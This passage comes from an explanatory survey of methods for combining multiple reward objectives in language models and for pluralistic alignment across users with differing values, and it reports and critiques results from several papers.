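Somebody still has to supply the weights for an ambiguous request. A user who sets sense A to 100% has told the model what they meant, just as if they had answered a clarifying question. Intermediate weights don't produce a mixture of readings, since a 70/30 weighted sum favours sense A every time.

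### Merging models and combining policies

A developer can also train separately for each component and combine the results afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one model, fine-tune a copy of it for each reward, and then average the copies' parameters:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, where the λs are the chosen weights and add up to 1

It isn't obvious that averaging two neural networks should work. Rame and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that, on each reward, the merged model does at least as well as the same weighted average of the separate models' scores. They prove that this approximately holds in a simplified setting where the models have stayed close together, which fine-tuning from a shared starting point encourages. In their summarisation experiments with LLaMA-7B, merging two trained models gave a range of trade-offs about as good as those from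 many separate training runs. On a measure where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for separate runs.

**PRISM**, from Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, combines predictions instead of parameters. It trains one policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns what fails on any of them. All of them share a single language model and differ in a short learned prefix. For each next token, PRISM adds up the logits:

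combined logit = α₁*z*₁ + α₂*z*₂ + … − γ*z*₋

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ come from the policies for the separate rewards, *z*₋ comes from the negative policy, and the sum of the αs, minus γ, is 1. This is meant to keep conflicting rewards from competing within one update. Memory and computation grow with the number of rewards, but running the policies in parallel keeps the delay close to that of a single policy.

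On two sets of science questions, scored on format and correctness, PRISM beat the strongest alternative by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points with three small models. The 17.8-point lead comes mostly from format. On the harder set, 81% of PRISM's answers had the required format, against 28% for the best alternative, but only 33% were correct, against 31%. The 8.0-point lead seems to be an arithmetic error, because averaging the published component scores as for the other methods gives 2.6.

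Liang and colleagues also changed the weights after training, on a test of tool use. They compared three settings, which gave most weight to correctness, format or reasoning length, and each produced the highest value of the measure it favoured. The effect on correctness was small, with 31.5% in the setting that favoured it and 31.1% in the main results.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, compared all three approaches with a method of their own, LambdaMix. It adds one small trainable component, called an adapter, to a frozen model for each objective. During training, the same weights determine how much each adapter contributes and how much each reward counts. The table shows how far average scores moved with Qwen3.5-9B as the weights went from one extreme to the other:

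| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1.93 | 1.98 | 29 points |
| Merged models (linear averaging) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 26 points |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.38 | 3 points |
| PRISM | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1 point |

PRISM hardly responded to its weights, but the original might do better than this re-implementation, which trained an adapter for 500 updates. Liang and colleagues updated the shared model itself and ran one set of their experiments for 6,000 steps. The test may also have understated how well weights in the prompt work, because the prompts named the objectives with labels such as "pku\_helpfulness". Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the description of the objectives reduced the range at the extremes.

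Combining policies is better suited to qualities that vary by degree, such as caution, than to different readings, because an SQL query either has the brackets or doesn't. Suppose one policy has learned sense A and opens the bracket 99% of the time, while another has learned sense B and opens it 1% of the time. Adding their logits with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and leaving out the negative policy, gives odds of 99^0.4, or about 6.3 to 1, in favor of sense A. The combined policy would therefore choose sense A in 86% of cases, which is neither the 70% share of users who want it nor a consistent choice of one reading.

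### Who chooses the components

Rame and colleagues object that fixing the trade-off before training leaves engineers to decide about other people's preferences and makes that decision harder to see. Vector rewards let someone else choose the weights later, but a developer still chooses the components, and changing the weights cannot recover a distinction that the components don't capture.

Two responses with the same vector are interchangeable under VPO's reward. If the components for a database question were valid syntax and speed, both film queries would probably get the same scores, and a set containing both would score no higher than a set containing only one of them. On three of the tasks, the training program removes answers with identical vectors as duplicates.

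A vector of tests has the same weakness if all the tests assume one reading. In the MBPP exercise that asks for the maximum value in a mixed list, the tests expect the largest integer. A program that returns the largest integer passes both on a list with no decimals and on a list that contains 7 and 7.5, so it scores (1, 1). A program that returns the largest *number* fails on the second list and scores (1, 0). It is therefore not Pareto-optimal, and VPO does nothing to preserve it. If the developer adds a test that expects 7.5 as a separate component, the scores become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and both programs are supported.

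Each reading can therefore be a component of the reward vector, provided that someone lists the readings for the training prompts. The list can differ between prompts. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, each problem's vector had one component per test, and VPO drew weightings of the same length. A database question could have one component per known valid query, worth 1 or 0, like the reward functions for ROSA.

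With such components, uniform weightings add less reward for each further reading a set covers. If a question has three readings, a set scores 0.33 for covering one, 0.50 for two, and 0.61 for all three. Putting the whole weight on one reading at a time would add 0.33 for each reading covered, which better fits users who each mean one thing. Under both schemes, extra wrong answers don't lower the reward, which is also true of IntentRL's reward for ambiguous questions.

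The methods differ most in how they handle a new prompt, which comes with no list of readings. Rewarded soups and PRISM need a trained model or prefix for each component, and nobody can train one in advance for a reading specific to one prompt, such as "the budget applies only to the thrillers". They could at most cover preferences that recur across prompts, such as a literal or a loose interpretation. A policy that takes weights from the prompt is more flexible, since the components can be described in words. Lee and colleagues found that a policy trained on one pair of objectives could follow weights for another, with four to five times the range of the untrained model. But both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective in the second pair was new, and somebody would still have to write the readings into the prompt.

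VPO needs the components only during training. Afterwards, the model has to find the readings of a new request by itself. IntentRL's results on unfamiliar databases suggest that a model can learn to do this, at least for one kind of request. However, IntentRL used a different reward, and people had to write down the valid readings before training. Under VPO, an answer based on a reading that nobody listed would score 0 on every component, the same as a query that doesn't run.

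## Pluralistic alignment when readers differ in values

A clarifying question can't settle a conflict of values, such as a disagreement about what counts as a fair summary of a political dispute. **Pluralistic alignment** means training or designing models to serve people whose values differ, without averaging those values into one set.

### Three aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Suppose residents of a city ask "Should we move part of the police budget to social services?", and that 70% of them would say yes and 30% no. (These figures are again invented.)

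- An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. It would set out the case for moving the money and the case against in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- A *steerable* model answers from a perspective that someone has specified. Asked for a police union's view, it would argue for keeping the budget as it is.
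- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It would say yes in 70% of conversations and no in the rest.

These aims conflict. A model that always presents both cases gives everyone much the same response, so its answers don't match the 70/30 split. If it matches the split instead, each resident hears only one side, chosen by chance. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to do everything, and they suggest different uses for each kind. For example, matching a population helps researchers simulate a survey, while presenting the range of views is more useful to someone seeking advice.

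The difference between the first and third aims also affects how to interpret the loss of variety after post-training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of this loss is only apparent, because aligned models drop irrelevant content and write longer responses that combine what the base model would have spread over several samples. That explanation can't apply to multiple-choice surveys, where a response has no room for a second answer. On a set of international survey questions, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues found that the distance between Gemma 7B's answers and those of Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after post-training, where 0 means identical distributions.

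### Covering the range with community models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that gets its range of views from several small models. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. For each question, every copy writes a comment, and a larger model summarises the six comments in one response.

The same six models can serve the other two aims. For steering, the larger model picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its answer on it. For matching a population, the larger model reads each comment separately and gives each possible answer a probability. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting them by each community's share of the population. If the larger model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after reading a supporter's comment and 0.10 after reading an opponent's,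 weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70.

The researchers measured coverage with a dataset that lists the values at stake in everyday and political situations, using a classifier to check how many of them a response reflected. With ChatGPT as the larger model, the system covered 29% of the listed values, about one and a half times as many as the best alternative. Adding models trained on cultural texts from each continent raised coverage to 38%, which still left out most of the listed values.

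A community can have its own model and still have its views left out of the summary. On average, only 51% of the community models' comments were reflected in at least one sentence of the final response, and about a third of the response's sentences came from none of the comments. The results also depend on which communities are modeled. With the original six models, trained mostly on American text, the system's match with national survey answers improved by 26% for the United States but only 9% for Nigeria.

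A successor, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), trains a single small model to give the range of views directly. This removes the summarising step, but presumably also means that a missing community can't be added without retraining.

### Inferring what kind of user is asking

A steerable model needs to know which perspective to take. Users can state it, or a system can infer it from their earlier choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces **variational preference learning** (VPL), which uses inference. VPL gives the reward model an extra input *z*, a short list of numbers that represents what the system can't observe directly about the user.

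Nobody labels *z*. An encoder network reads a few comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution q(*z*) over the values that might describe them. The reward model then scores a response as r(*y*, *z*), and the usual Bradley–Terry formula turns two such scores into a predicted vote. Training maximizes

(average over *z* drawn from q of log P(the person's vote | *z*)) − KL(q(*z*) ‖ prior)

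The first term rewards a *z* that explains the person's votes. The second keeps the encoder close to a prior distribution, so it represents someone as unusual only when their votes provide evidence for it. The only extra data needed is a record of which votes came from the same person.

Such evidence adds up quickly. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two types of resident, with the same 70/30 split, and that each resident picks the summary that leans their way 80% of the time. A resident who picks the sceptical summary once is an opponent with probability 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. A second such choice raises this to 87%.

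Comparisons don't fix the scale of rewards, so one user type's scores may be far larger than another's. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each raw score with the average probability that a user of that type prefers the response to others in the data. This is the Borda count again, but calculated within one type, so the majority can't outvote the minority.

The table gives the share of votes each reward model predicted correctly, with GPT-2 as the underlying language model. The distributional model is from Siththaranjan and colleagues.

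| Simulated users | One score | Distribution of scores | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types who disagree about pets | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two types: one values helpfulness, the other honesty | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Four types, each with its own criterion | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The other models had little chance of scoring well on these tests because Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the pet lovers disagreed and, in the other two datasets, removed pairs on which all types agreed. The drop in VPL's own accuracy, from 75% to 61% when the number of types rose from two to four, is more informative. Real people don't fall into four types with one criterion each, and Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic data as the paper's main limitation.

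Poddar and colleagues tested only reward models in their language-model experiments. They did not train a language model policy to write for different users, though they did train policies for simulated robots and navigation. In those tasks, choosing the comparisons expected to reveal the most about *z* halved the number of questions needed.

### Matching a population's answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reproduce a spread of answers. They compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individuals' ratings, poems of one form and random draws from distributions. Each training example gives a description of the task, then many outputs in random order. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the description or the questions.

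When the model predicts the first output, it has seen only the description, so it does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the data. This trains it to match the spread of answers. It learns steering from the later outputs, because several answers from one person help predict the next. A fifth of the examples omit the description, so the model has to rely on the outputs alone. Training makes a single pass through the data, which discourages memorising particular answers.

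The researchers tested three models on survey questions from many countries, taken from a source they had not used in training. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers, where lower is better:

| Model | Base | Ordinary instruction tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

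Most of the advantage over instruction tuning was already present in the base models. Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched people better than the base model in 10 cases, equally well in 10 and worse in one. However, these scores cover only valid answers. The base models put about half of their probability on valid answers, while the models with Spectrum Tuning put over 90% on them, which makes the tuned models usable without a list of options to choose from. In another test, the tuned Gemma model produced 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts when given only a description, compared with 6.2 for the better of the other two versions.

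Both the format and the data made a difference. With equally small training sets, the average divergence was 0.111 for ordinary capability tasks and 0.086 for the survey-like collection.

The tuned models did worse than instruction-tuned ones on general capability tests and often ignored requirements such as "in five words". They are better suited to simulating residents' answers than to helping a resident think about the police budget.

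Without human data to match, a model's estimate of a population's preferences depends heavily on which model is used. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* found that models gave stable distributions over travel destinations when prompted repeatedly. But the distributions diverged by 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes, and by only 0.13 to 0.33 when the described traveller or context changed. Stable answers are therefore not evidence that a model represents the population accurately.

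### Raising the worst-off group's reward

The three aims describe what a model should output. A developer who trains one policy for everybody also has to decide how much each group counts. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose maximizing the average reward of whichever group currently does worst:

max over π of [min over groups *u* of (average of r_*u*(*y*) over π's responses)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

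The algorithm infers the groups from annotators' votes. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best fits their votes. It then retrains each reward model on its own annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, at each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward under the current policy and trains the policy on that group's reward.

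Suppose a one-sided summary of the police dispute is worth 1 to the group it favours and 0 to the other, and there is no KL penalty. If the policy favours the 70% majority with probability *p*, the average value is again highest at *p* = 1, where the minority gets 0. The max-min rule maximises the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 0.5.

There are rules in between. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues give a family of them:

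W = (average over people of *v*^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

Here *v* is what a person gets, and a larger α gives more weight to those who get least. At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Applied to each resident's average value under the policy, it gives:

| Rule | Summaries that favour the majority | W |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 100% | 0.70 |
| α = 0.5 | 84% | 0.58 |
| α = 1 | 70% | 0.54 |
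| Max-min (α → ∞) | 50% | 0.50 |

At α = 1 the best policy reproduces the population's split, so matching a distribution is one way of weighing the groups against each other. The choice of rule matters less if a good compromise exists. A summary worth 0.9 to everyone beats all four policies, but one worth 0.6 to everyone loses to the one-sided policy under averaging and beats the mixtures under the other three rules.

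Chakraborty and colleagues tested their max-min method with annotators simulated by GPT-4. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices with 72% accuracy and the minority's with 42%, which is worse than guessing. Policies trained on that reward model beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With the max-min method, the figures were 57.5% and 60%.

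The majority thus lost nothing, but that may be because the two groups' wishes were compatible. They certainly were in a smaller experiment, where one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, since a review can be both. It is harder to satisfy both groups on the police question. The main tests also used only 50 prompts, and the algorithm was given the correct number of groups.

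### How pluralistic current models are

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The people chose among responses to everyday requests, such as travel tips or writing help. Some responses leaned towards traditional values, some towards secular values, some towards security over self-expression, and some were balanced.

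In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of people. This figure comes from applying a cut-off to each of these two dimensions. Most people scored near the middle, so many of the other 59% may want a balanced answer rather than a traditional one.

This narrowness carries over into the training data. When the researchers sampled four responses to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Annotators can't choose a response they aren't shown, and none of the four alignment methods tested could learn traditional or security-minded preferences from such sets.

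Asking one model for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised the share of response sets with a traditional response to 60%. Training on these sets worked better than training on ordinary samples from all 21 models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025) measured what share of the views on a question a response represents, as judged by 1,208 Americans. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Because such studies are slow and expensive, the researchers also built an automated version, whose ranking correlates at 0.88 with the human one.

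A high score isn't always good, though. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can appear more pluralistic just by generating more views, including ones nobody holds. Automated judges might miss this, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that language models overestimate how many distinct views a text contains and misread concessions to the other side.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a response neutral if two opposing sides approve of it equally and no other response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. When such a response exists, the max-min rule would pick it too. The researchers had 7,434 Americans rate responses to questions on 20 disputed issues, including whether to shift police funding to social services.

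The response that most often came closest to this ideal gave each side one short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Approval of these balanced responses differed between the sides by less than 5% on average. People approved more of responses that took their own side, but by less than 10%. The default responses of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from liberals on average, while Grok's did not.

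This is the most encouraging result in the area because it suggests that a single answer can satisfy most people on both sides. It depends on there being two sides, which the researchers defined in advance with one survey question per issue. An answer that gave a paragraph to each of eight sides would be tediously long. Stray and colleagues make a similar criticism of coverage scores, which always rise when a response adds another view, even though each addition makes the response longer and may put some readers off. Coverage and political neutrality can also favour different models. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between the two.

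### Which views are legitimate

With all of these methods, someone has to decide which views belong in the answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. But the result depends on whom the pollsters ask. A view with 3% support nationally could be the majority view in one town, so a 5% threshold would rule it out in a national poll but not in a poll of that town.

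*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes letting the set of legitimate views vary with the reference group. This makes it explicit that legitimacy depends on the group, but someone still has to choose the group. The most a developer can do is publish that choice and the threshold, so that people left out can object.

A related worry is false balance. If a model gives each side of every dispute a paragraph, it may present a settled fact as an open question. Stray and colleagues avoid this by studying only disputes about values. They would include "do you favor carbon taxes?" but not whether the climate is changing. But many real questions involve both values and facts. A resident who asks about the police budget will probably also want to know what happened to crime in cities that changed theirs, and there the space given to each claim should depend on the evidence. Sorensen,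 Moore and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models are bad at this.

### Personalisation, stereotypes and safety limits

Steering towards a user's perspective may only confirm what they already think. The benchmark in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits online discussions into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief, so models leave out more of the opposing side even without personalised training.

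The evidence is mixed on whether people want agreeable responses. In the English part of Community Alignment, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the response people chose was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 15.7%, and no different in the rest. Together with the small loss of approval for balanced answers, this suggests that a model could adapt its tone and level of detail to a user and still present opposing arguments without losing many users.

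Inferring a perspective also risks stereotyping. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues warn that broad categories hide differences among the people they describe, and that attributes may need to be considered together. VPL carries less of this risk than a system that relies on age or religion, because it uses only the person's own choices, but it can still misjudge people. In the earlier example, a model that wrote for opponents after a single sceptical choice would be wrong about 37% of the residents who made that choice.

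The model would also be choosing a perspective without saying so, which is harder to notice than a misplaced budget condition because a one-sided summary looks complete to someone who hasn't heard the other side. As with the film request, it can say which perspective it has assumed, or ask the user which one they want.

Every version of pluralism needs limits. A model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the hateful ones in proportion to how common they are, and *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges that someone could plug in a community model trained on hateful posts. The max-min rule is especially vulnerable. If one group is satisfied only by answers that the developer wants to rule out, that group may remain the worst off, and every update will then push the policy towards those answers.

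Developers therefore have to exclude some views or reward functions before balancing the rest. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues allow for such restrictions in their definition of a reasonable answer. Someone still has to decide what to exclude, but this is a narrower question, since people who disagree about police budgets may still agree that a model shouldn't help anyone attack a police station.
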